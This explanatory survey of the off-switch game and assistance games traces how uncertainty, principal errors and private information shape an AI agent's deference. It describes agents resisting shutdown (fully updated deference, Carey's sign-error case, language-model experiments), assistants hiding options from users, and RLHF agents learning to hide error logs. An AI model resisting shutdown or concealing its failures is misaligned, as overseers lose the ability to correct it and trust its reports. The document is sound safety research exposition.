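The formula follows from a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)]. When μ is positive, the agent's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the first term leaves −μ times the probability that the human stops the agent. When μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the first term remains μ times the probability that she lets it go ahead. The proof sketch in the paper swaps these two cases, but the theorem is correct.

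The agent's belief about the tour has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 16. A normal belief with the same mean and standard deviation gives these values, with β per euro:

| Principal | Gain because corrections follow U | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 6.33 | 0.90 | 5.43 |
| β = 0.1 | 4.37 | 0.93 | 3.44 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.99 | −0.35 |

At β = 0.1, the human would allow a €30 loss about 5% of the time, and the agent should still wait for her decision. If β falls to 0.01, she would allow it 43% of the time, and the agent should act without her.

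*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that normally distributed beliefs and Boltzmann errors are both usually unrealistic. It drops these assumptions and shows that, for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. The trade-off between the agent's uncertainty and the principal's errors therefore does not depend on the two assumptions.

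### The cost of too much uncertainty

Making an agent very uncertain, as Theorem 2 may suggest designers should, would also make it worse at choosing which action to propose.

Suppose there are two tours, one of museums and one of restaurants, and Nora would enjoy exactly one of them. Her past trips make it 99% likely that she would prefer the restaurants. The agent proposes that tour, she answers without error, and waiting is worth €9.90. Now suppose the agent's designer makes it ignore her past trips, so it considers her equally likely to prefer either tour and proposes one at random. By its own estimate, Δ rises from 0.3 to 5, and it will wait for a principal who errs up to 25% of the time. But she rejects half of its proposals, so its help is worth only €5 to her.

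Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where an agent receives a noisy estimate of each customer's preferences. The agent was most valuable to customers when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value, and the reduction was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers therefore have to get the agent's uncertainty roughly right rather than keep adding more to make it safer, and several objections to the off-switch game start from this requirement.

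### Deferring and learning

The comparison with free information holds only if the principal is rational. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent that defers gives up the option of going ahead after hearing "stop", whereas the classic theorem about free information covers an agent that learns and then chooses freely.

In his example, Alice's assistant is considering booking her a hotel and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking than by deferring to her. If her answer is misleading 2% of the time, listening to her first would do no harm, but the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

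Neth also doubts that every agent would value information. The classic theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance of updating incorrectly. Theorem 1 still holds, because these objections concern agents and principals outside its assumptions, but they undermine the suggestion that any agent unsure of its principal's wishes will defer.

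Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human is the only source of information about U in their game. If there were others, the agent might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself. Suppose an agent that would otherwise wait for Nora's answer can read her old reviews of walking tours, and misjudges her taste from them 5% of the time. Nora herself errs 10% of the time, independently of the reviews. If the reviews suggest that she enjoys tours, buying the ticket is worth about €9.50 and asking her first is worth about €8.80. If they suggest that she doesn't, the agent should switch itself off without asking.

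*The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration". If Nora were rational, however, the reviews would make no difference, because waiting for her would already be worth €8, as much as the agent could earn if it knew her taste exactly.

### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls it the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to reduce its uncertainty. Once it has learned all it can from people, it has no reason to defer to them. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and then act.

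Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only of the colour. People hope that this uncertainty will make it let them turn it off, but instead it asks them for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips.

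The same thing can happen to Nora. Suppose her agent assumes that she would enjoy either the museum tour or the restaurant tour and has never considered that she might dislike both. At first it defers to her because it doesn't know which to buy. Then she mentions that she finds restaurants less dull than museums, and it becomes certain that the restaurant tour is worth €10 to her. When she says stop, it can explain this only as a mistake on her part. If it allows for even a small chance of mistakes, it buys the ticket.

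The post also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell replied that such an agent is certain of something false, which should never happen if its prior gives some probability to every goal that people might have. He added that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it. If observing is certain to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about, but if people might object, for instance because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it should announce its plan and give them a chance to stop it.

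Russell also argued that small errors would be tolerable. If the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that gives them at least 99.9% of the value, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It would then act on the average of the remaining possibilities, and he expects that average to be far from human values with any learning rule that people can write down today. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives a small example in which the evidence runs out early. If the same action is best under both the true goal and another goal, an agent using ordinary IRL never becomes certain of the true one, even when it watches a perfectly rational person.

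Yudkowsky also said that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to switch off, which is different from an AI that people can switch off. If a line of the rule were missing, the AI would not let anyone add it.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Theorem 1 does not settle this. The theorem still holds after the agent has learned everything, because Δ never falls below 0 with a rational principal. But as the agent becomes certain, Δ shrinks towards 0 and leaves no margin for the principal's mistakes. This does little harm if the agent's model is right, because a "stop" it ignores really was a mistake. But people need the off switch most when the model is wrong, and the agent's remaining uncertainty may then give it no reason to leave the switch alone. The objection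 therefore defeats the broader hope that uncertainty keeps an agent correctable despite errors in its design.

### Errors in the agent's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already shown how a small programming error could have this effect. In Carey's game, the reward parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action. The agent doesn't know θ, but it has the correct prior and assumes that her recommendations are wrong less than 1% of the time.

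In 10% of cases, the agent's reward function has a sign error that makes the risky action appear to be worth 54 instead of −50 when θ is 1. The faulty agent is still uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but the risky action now looks better for both values of θ, so no recommendation can change its choice. In 5% of all cases, the agent has the error and θ is 1. It then takes the risky action and loses 50, which lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5. She can earn at most 2 in the other cases, so her expected reward is negative whatever she does.

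Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores this as well. Carey then tries several repairs:

- If engineers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown command, the human can recommend the safe action and shut down any agent that does something else. She earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.
- If the agent can reach its goal by a route where the command doesn't work, the faulty agent takes that route and the large losses return.
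- A big reward for shutting down solves this problem, but then an agent without the error shuts down too and does nothing useful.
- The designer can instead make shutdown worth exactly what the agent expects to earn by continuing. This works if avoiding the command costs the agent a little, but fails if it gains a little, perhaps by putting the button's hardware to another use.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the agent's belief about U is correct. Carey thinks an off switch should not need that assumption, since people want the switch for when other safeguards have failed. He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that still works if the prior or the reward function is wrong. The agent would also need some incentive to keep the module. He thinks CIRL could probably describe such systems, so his objection is to relying on the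 agent's uncertainty about U alone.

Researchers made the agent uncertain about the reward function because they could not write down the right one. But if people can send misleading signals, as in Neth's argument, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Russell assumes that a sufficiently broad prior avoids this difficulty. Carey's case shows that a broad prior over θ is not enough if the formula that turns θ into reward is wrong.

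### Recent work on corrigibility

Some recent work defends the idea that a request to shut down is evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that this describes what the agent wants before anyone has asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

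Nora's agent, likewise, would rather buy the tour ticket than be switched off, but that preference reverses if Nora, who is fairly reliable, tells it to stop. Thorstad sees this as the lesson of CIRL, and argues that anyone who expects catastrophic resistance to shutdown must show why an agent would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. Yudkowsky and Carey describe ways an agent could become confused, but neither shows how likely these are.

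Experiments with language models provide limited evidence about the off-switch game. In a study discussed by Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team found that three leading models stopped resisting when told how to comply, or when told the reason for the shutdown. These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. The experiments don't test the off-switch game itself, because nothing in the task gave the models a reason to think that continuing would harm anyone.

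Other researchers try to make agents corrigible without relying on uncertainty. One proposal, which builds on Thornley's work, is to train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this in simple grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. Thorstad objects that these agents forgo coins they could have collected. In one game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, an ordinary agent usually presses it and collects more coins. The neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring.

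*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can tamper with its reward, and the reward function wrongly gives some catastrophes a positive score. As in Carey's game, the reward function is wrong about the outcomes that matter most.

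Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for acting without approval. Such an agent would propose the tour and wait even if it were 99% sure of Nora's taste and knew that she errs 10% of the time. Waiting would leave her €0.72 worse off on average than if the agent acted without approval.

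The proof allows for imperfectly learned scores. In the one-round game, the bound on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the errors in the agent's scores and planning. Nayebi leaves the task of making those errors small to machine learning. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent that an attacker may have modified will ever violate the conditions, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

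Fully updated deference is no longer a problem for this agent, because its reason for waiting doesn't depend on what it has yet to learn. But the toddler is a problem again, since the agent would wait for his approval too. Nayebi shows that an agent can be corrigible and still leave people worse off. His guarantee that people benefit on average holds only if the overseer stops every action she should expect to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself does no harm on average.

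## When the agent knows things the principal does not

In the off-switch game, Nora knows what the walking tour is worth to her, and the agent knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. In practice, the agent often has relevant information that she lacks. If the agent has seen a forecast of heavy rain and only Nora knows how much she minds getting wet, neither can work out alone what the ticket is worth. Garber and colleagues study this situation in the partially observable off-switch game, where each player may see something the other does not.

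### The partially observable off-switch game

The game has one round. The state of the world is random, and each player receives a private observation that may depend on it. The agent and the principal then have the same choices as in the original off-switch game. Their shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead.

Both players know the rules and the probability of each state. The principal is perfectly rational, and answering the agent costs her nothing.

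The main example is the File Deletion Game. Suppose Nora wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| Nora's version | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
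|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so Nora stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she allows it. Averaged over the four combinations, they earn (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They do better if the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Nora still stops the agent on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, and they now earn (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies earns as much.

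If the agent asked about legacy code, Nora's answer would be wrong every time, because she doesn't know which code she is deciding about. She would stop the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. For legacy code, waiting for her answer is worth −0.5 on average, switching off is worth 0, and running the code is worth 1. The gain from waiting, Δ in the previous section, is therefore −1.5 even though the principal is rational.

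The result depends on both players having private information. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observation gives no information about the state beyond what the principal's gives, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always waits. The original off-switch game is one such case. If instead the principal's observation adds nothing to the agent's, the agent never needs to wait.

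### Why more information can mean less deference

An obvious remedy is for the agent to tell Nora which code it has. She can then decide correctly in all four cases, the agent can always wait, and they earn (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. If she told the agent her version instead, they would also earn 2, but the agent would never need to wait.

Extra information or messages never lower the players' payoff under the best pair of policies, because the players can always ignore them. This doesn't determine whether the agent will wait more or less often.

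In a variant of the File Deletion Game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Nora's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first Nora sees only the first digit of her version. She stops the agent if the digit is 1 and lets the agent proceed if it is 2. The agent always waits, and they earn (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

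Now suppose Nora sees the whole version number. If the agent kept waiting, she would allow versions 1.1 and 2.0, and they would earn an average of 7/6. But her decisions on the two older versions are right for code B and wrong for code A, so the agent should run code A without asking, which raises the average to 8/6. They earn more than when Nora knew less, but the agent now waits only half the time.

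Making the agent less informed can also backfire. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs waits in two thirds of cases. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it waits in only one third.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Suppose Nora has one of four computers and the agent has one of three scripts, with all twelve combinations equally likely:

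| Nora's computer | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

This example is from Garber and colleagues, with rescaled payoffs and one correction. Script 3 earns 3 on computer 3, where their rescaled payoff would be 2. With 2, always waiting would tie for best when the agent has two messages, so the example would not prove their point.

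| Messages the agent can choose from | Its best policy | Average payoff | How often it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait with every script | 5.00 | 100% |
| Two | Wait with scripts 1 and 2 and say which it is; run script 3 at once | 6.58 | 67% |
| Three | Wait with every script and say which it is | 6.92 | 100% |

Without messages, Nora can safely allow the agent to go ahead only on computer 4. Two messages let her tell script 1 from script 2, either of which does serious damage on the wrong computer. That leaves no message for script 3. If script 3 shared a message with script 2 and the agent always waited, they would earn 6.50. Running script 3 without asking earns slightly more because it does little harm where it fails. With a third message, the agent can always tell Nora which script it has, so it goes back to always waiting.

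Making script 3 more common and its payoffs correspondingly smaller can bring the agent's probability of waiting arbitrarily close to zero. Messages from the principal can make the agent wait more often. In another example, removing her single yes-or-no message reduces how often the agent waits from 40% of cases to 20%.

Garber and colleagues explain all of this by noting that new information or a new message lets the players run the action in combinations of states they couldn't single out before. The best of these combinations may require the agent to wait more or wait less. The examples prove that both can happen, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed games.

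### When asking has a cost

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many states and drops the assumption that asking carries no penalty. The agent chooses between acting and asking, and the human chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. The original game is the special case with one decision and a human who always oversees. In the extended game, the agent asks because of the rewards it has learned, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about the human's goal.

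*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a human and an agent that each have private information. Each question carries a penalty, and the human incurs another if she oversees the agent instead of trusting it.

In the File Deletion Game, when the code is modern, Nora needs to step in only on version 1.0, where stopping the code saves 5. If a question lowers the payoff by c and her oversight lowers it by d, asking is worth (5 − d) / 2 − c more than running the code without asking. With c = 1 and d = 2, this is 0.5, so the agent should ask. With c = 1 and d above 3, it shouldn't. An agent's failure to ask may therefore mean only that asking would lower Nora's payoff overall.

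### When an assistant reduces what the principal sees

So far Nora has worked out what it means when the agent waits. Garber and colleagues also consider a principal who decides on her own observation alone. They think this may be more realistic, citing experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead. The agent's best response to this simpler principal can also be found in polynomial time, whereas finding the best pair of policies in their game is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

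With such a principal, more information can lower the payoff. In one example, these six combinations are equally likely:

| Principal's observation | Agent sees A | Agent sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the principal can tell all three observations apart, she allows the action only at 1, because it is worth −0.5 on average at 2. She and the agent then earn 2/6, or 0.33. If she can tell only whether she is at 3, she allows the action at both 1 and 2, because it is worth 0.25 on average across the two. The agent then waits when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and they earn 3/6, or 0.5. An agent that could choose what she sees would therefore benefit her by giving her the vaguer observation.

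*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines when this happens more generally. Its games are like CIRL, except that each player may see only part of the world. The principal can't always work out what the agent believes, so the shortcut that reduces CIRL to a single-actor problem isn't available.

They say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but told the principal more. One signal tells her more than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could turn the first into the second by adding noise, but couldn't turn the second into the first. They give three reasons why an assistant that shares her goal might interfere.

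The assistant may know something that it cannot tell the user directly. Suppose she is choosing from a list of four versions of a software package, only one of which works with the rest of her system. The assistant knows which one, but it can only remove versions from the list. Without help, she has a 25% chance of picking the right one. If the assistant removes the other three, she is certain to pick it. In games like this, every optimal pair of policies includes such removals, and she can take the list at face value.

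Despite appearances, this is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker, as long as the principal knows the assistant's policy. If the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere, if interference is judged by its whole policy instead of each action.

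The assistant may also need to learn a preference that the human's ordinary choices don't reveal. If her options are alike in the respect that matters later, the assistant can't learn the preference from her choice. By misrepresenting the options, the assistant can make her choice informative. This would be unnecessary if she used her choices as a code, but the two would have to agree on the code first, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

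Finally, she may make more mistakes when she has more information. Suppose one of two settings is better than the other, by 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a full manual also gives the exact difference. With only the summary, she expects a difference of 4. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she then picks the better setting 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, she picks it only 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and her average falls to 3.86. For any finite β, there is some game in which the assistant has this reason to interfere.

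Different assumptions remove these incentives:

- If the assistant has no private information and the principal plays optimally, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.
- If the assistant can tell her everything it knows at no cost, it no longer needs to interfere in order to inform her.
- If both can tell each other everything, it doesn't need to interfere in order to learn her preferences either, even if she makes her ordinary choices without using a code.

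These theorems show that a good policy without interference exists, but a learning algorithm may not find it. Emmons and colleagues also doubt that free and perfect communication is realistic, since messages take the principal's time and she may misunderstand them.

In a simulation of the trade-off, a user chose one of five products. The user and the assistant each saw different attributes, and the assistant could hide products. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. As its private information increased, so did the best number of products to hide, but only up to a point, because hiding a product wasted what the user knew about it. The simulated user followed a simple formula, so these results don't show how real users would respond.

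Interference doesn't necessarily give the principal false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can allow for what it hides, and her probabilities remain accurate even though she is less certain. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues avoid calling interference deception. A real user who doesn't know the policy could still end up with false beliefs.

### Feedback from a principal who sees only part of the work

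Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a model's behaviour, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices and trains the model to maximise it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the people see only part of that behaviour while the algorithm assumes they see all of it.

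In this model, the person forms a belief about what happened and judges the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. The algorithm learns how good the behaviour looks to her. With deterministic observations and unlimited feedback, the resulting agent maximises this apparent value.

One of their examples involves an agent that can try to install some software. The person sees a log, but the agent can keep error messages out of it. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. If the log doesn't mention the software, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried or that it hid a failure, so she values an empty log at −3. The average values are then:

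| Agent's policy | True value | Value as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't try | 0 | −3 |
| Try and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Try and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, even though the principal is better off seeing them. RLHF would stop doing so only if the principal believed that the probability of a hidden failure, given an empty log, was above two thirds.

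Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the principal overestimate its work by more, on average, than the truly best policy would, so it looks better to her.

Greater suspicion doesn't solve the problem. Suppose attempts succeed only 10% of the time, and she is 90% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. Not trying is now best, with a true value of 0, but she values it at −5.4. Trying and showing errors has a true value of −3, and she values it correctly, so the agent learns to make attempts that mostly fail in order to avoid suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the agent does worse in order to make her underestimate its work less. They prove that if RLHF leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't optimal under RLHF, the learned policy has at least one of the two faults.

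The algorithm could instead account for what she sees and believes. In simulations of two small examples with two settings each, this produced the best policy in three of four cases, whereas ordinary RLHF did so in none, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. Even if the algorithm models her beliefs perfectly, her feedback can leave some values undetermined. For example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so her choices can't reveal how much she minds errors being hidden.

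An agent that plays an assistance game optimally can behave quite differently in a similar situation. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an installation again succeeds half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she can't tell which happened, so she shouldn't run it and earns 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its errors, because its reward is her payoff rather than how good its work looks to her.

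The fault that Lang et al. describe has also appeared in language models. Emmons et al. cite two 2024 studies (Wen et al. and Williams et al.) in which models optimised for human feedback learned to mislead people.

### What an outsider can tell from behaviour

In the off-switch and assistance games above, the agent shares the principal's goal. It acts without asking or hides something because the principal gains on average. But an agent with another goal could behave the same way. If a second agent in the File Deletion Game earned a commission whenever legacy code ran and nothing otherwise, it too would run legacy code at once, and it would lose nothing by waiting when the code is modern. Its log would match the helpful agent's in all four cases.

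This suggests that an outsider cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that does not defer is helping or harming the principal. Neither Garber and colleagues nor Emmons and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves; it is an inference from their games. Emmons and colleagues come closest when they write that assistants may interfere for "a mix of good and bad reasons". They suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. Garber and colleagues warn that avoiding shutdown may be worrying even when it maximises the shared payoff, because a payoff function may leave out part of what the principal wants.

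The inference holds for a fixed set of payoffs, but an outsider who can change them might be able to tell the two agents apart. If legacy code on version 2.0 reduced Nora's payoff by 9 instead of 1, the helpful agent would no longer run it unasked, while the agent on commission still would. To use this test, the outsider must know what Nora wants and what each agent knew when it acted, and neither can be read from a log of actions.

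A rule that the agent must always wait is much easier to check, because any unapproved action breaks it, whatever the agent's motive. In the File Deletion Game, the rule lowers the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. If the agent must also report which code it has, the payoff rises to 2, and an outsider can compare the report with the code.

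## Principals who act in order to teach

An agent that watches its principal often can't tell which of several goals explains her action. The principal can help by choosing actions partly for what they reveal about her goal, as she did with the paperclips and staples. Researchers call such a principal pedagogic. A pragmatic agent assumes that she chose her action partly to inform it, while a literal agent assumes that she is only doing the task. The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics. Someone who hears that some of the guests have arrived usually concludes that others haven't, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

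The reduction of CIRL to a single-actor problem assumes that the principal never errs and that both players have agreed on a plan. Without these assumptions, the agent needs beliefs about her goal, she needs beliefs about the agent's beliefs, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid this regress by adapting a model that cognitive scientists had developed for human teachers and learners. In each turn, the principal sees the agent's action and then chooses her own with a probability that follows the Boltzmann model:

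P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

Unlike in ordinary IRL, Q here depends on the agent's belief b. An action that informs the agent leads to better help later, which raises its Q and makes the principal more likely to choose it. The agent updates its belief using the probabilities with which she chooses each action. Her choices and the agent's interpretation of them therefore depend on each other, and Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point where the two are consistent. In the original cognitive model, the teacher wants the learner to believe the right thing, whereas the principal here wants the task done well and teaches only as far as that helps.

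Solutions have been computed for a simulated kitchen in which only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one case, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits, whereas someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. The pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, while a literal robot that sees the same actions does not.

With four possible recipes, all equally likely at first, the pairs prepared the right one this often:

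| Human's reliability | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

No people took part, and the comparison changes the human and the robot together, so we can't tell which change made the difference. There may also be more than one fixed point, just as Nora could mark either the flight she wanted or the one she didn't. Fisac and colleagues left open how a robot should settle on the code that people find natural.

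### A faster way to plan

Malik and colleagues can do without the coordinator's decision rules because the principal knows θ. Planning runs backwards from the last turn, so when the planner evaluates a plan σ for the robot, it already knows the value of whatever the robot would do after each human action. It can therefore look up her best action for each θ:

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · V_σ′(s′, θ)

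The maximum is over her actions a^H, the sum is over the next states s′, and σ′ is the rest of the robot's plan after it sees a^H. Malik and colleagues prove that this modified Bellman update still finds an optimal policy and reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|.

In Malik and colleagues' cooking game with two ingredients, each player can prepare either ingredient or nothing. At each step, the old planner chooses from 3³ × 3 = 81 combined actions with three recipes and 2,187 with six. The new planner always chooses from three, which made planning about 3,500 times faster for three recipes. With three ingredients, the new planner took five seconds, while the old one had not finished after two hours. The new planner also slows sharply as ingredients are added, so the researchers used approximate solvers for larger games.

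The update also works for a principal who makes mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. Her behaviour can follow any model in which these probabilities depend only on her Q values.

Some solutions include actions that are useful only as signals. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both contain meat and bread. If she wants soup, she starts with the tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, because preparing a shared ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. A robot that knows this can tell which recipe she wants from her first turn.

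Malik and colleagues also paired simulated humans with robots that had the wrong model of them. These are the success rates for robots that expected a human who never errs, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes:

| Human's actual behaviour | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, never errs | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, sometimes errs | 96% | 97% |
| Doesn't teach, never errs | 74% | 70% |
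| Doesn't teach, sometimes errs | 36% | 38% |

Whether the human taught mattered far more than whether the robot expected teaching. In the third row, the literal robot has the correct model and should do at least as well as the pragmatic one, so its lower score is presumably sampling error. One literal robot, which expected a human who makes Boltzmann errors, benefited less from teaching and succeeded only 75% of the time with a human who taught.

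### Whether people teach without being asked

In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. The pragmatic robot did significantly better only in the hardest version, with five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", and these labels may have influenced their answers. Many participants said they had behaved the same way with both robots. One said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

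Better evidence comes from *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), in which 80 pairs of people played 800 assistance games online. One player, the principal, had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. The other could move a block or pass. Nobody told the principals to teach, but they could often choose among first moves that were equally useful for the task and revealed different amounts about the goal. In one layout, moving a blue block to room C was consistent with six of the 48 possible goals, while uncovering another blue block was consistent with twelve. The principals' useful first moves ruled out more goals than useful moves picked at random.

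The helpers were more cautious, passing on over 40% of their first turns and usually starting to help later. Kumar and Steyvers think the helpers were waiting for more evidence, although they may also have been unsure which goals were possible. This suggests that people teach spontaneously, but a single informative move often isn't enough for a human partner.

### From a solitary human to a pragmatic robot

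Even with the modified update, planning over beliefs is too slow for many robots that must respond immediately. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which a short calculation gives an optimal answer.

Suppose Nora and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. Two are already in place, one on top of the other. To finish the low shape, they need two more blocks at the side. To finish the tall shape, they need one at the side and one on top. Nora places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1:

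| Nora's block, then the robot's | Reward if she wants the low shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Nora wants the low shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability b of only 0.25.

Lazarski and Fisac start with a human who works as if the robot weren't there. If she wants the low shape, she places her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, the side and the top are equally good first moves, so she chooses each half the time.

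The literal robot assumes that Nora is this solitary human. When she places her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives the low shape a probability of

b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This raises the robot's belief from 0.25 to just 0.40. It now expects a reward of 0.8 from placing its block at the side and 1.2 from placing it on top, so it chooses the top and completes the tall shape. If Nora places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and finishes it with a block at the side, so she gets the wrong shape either way.

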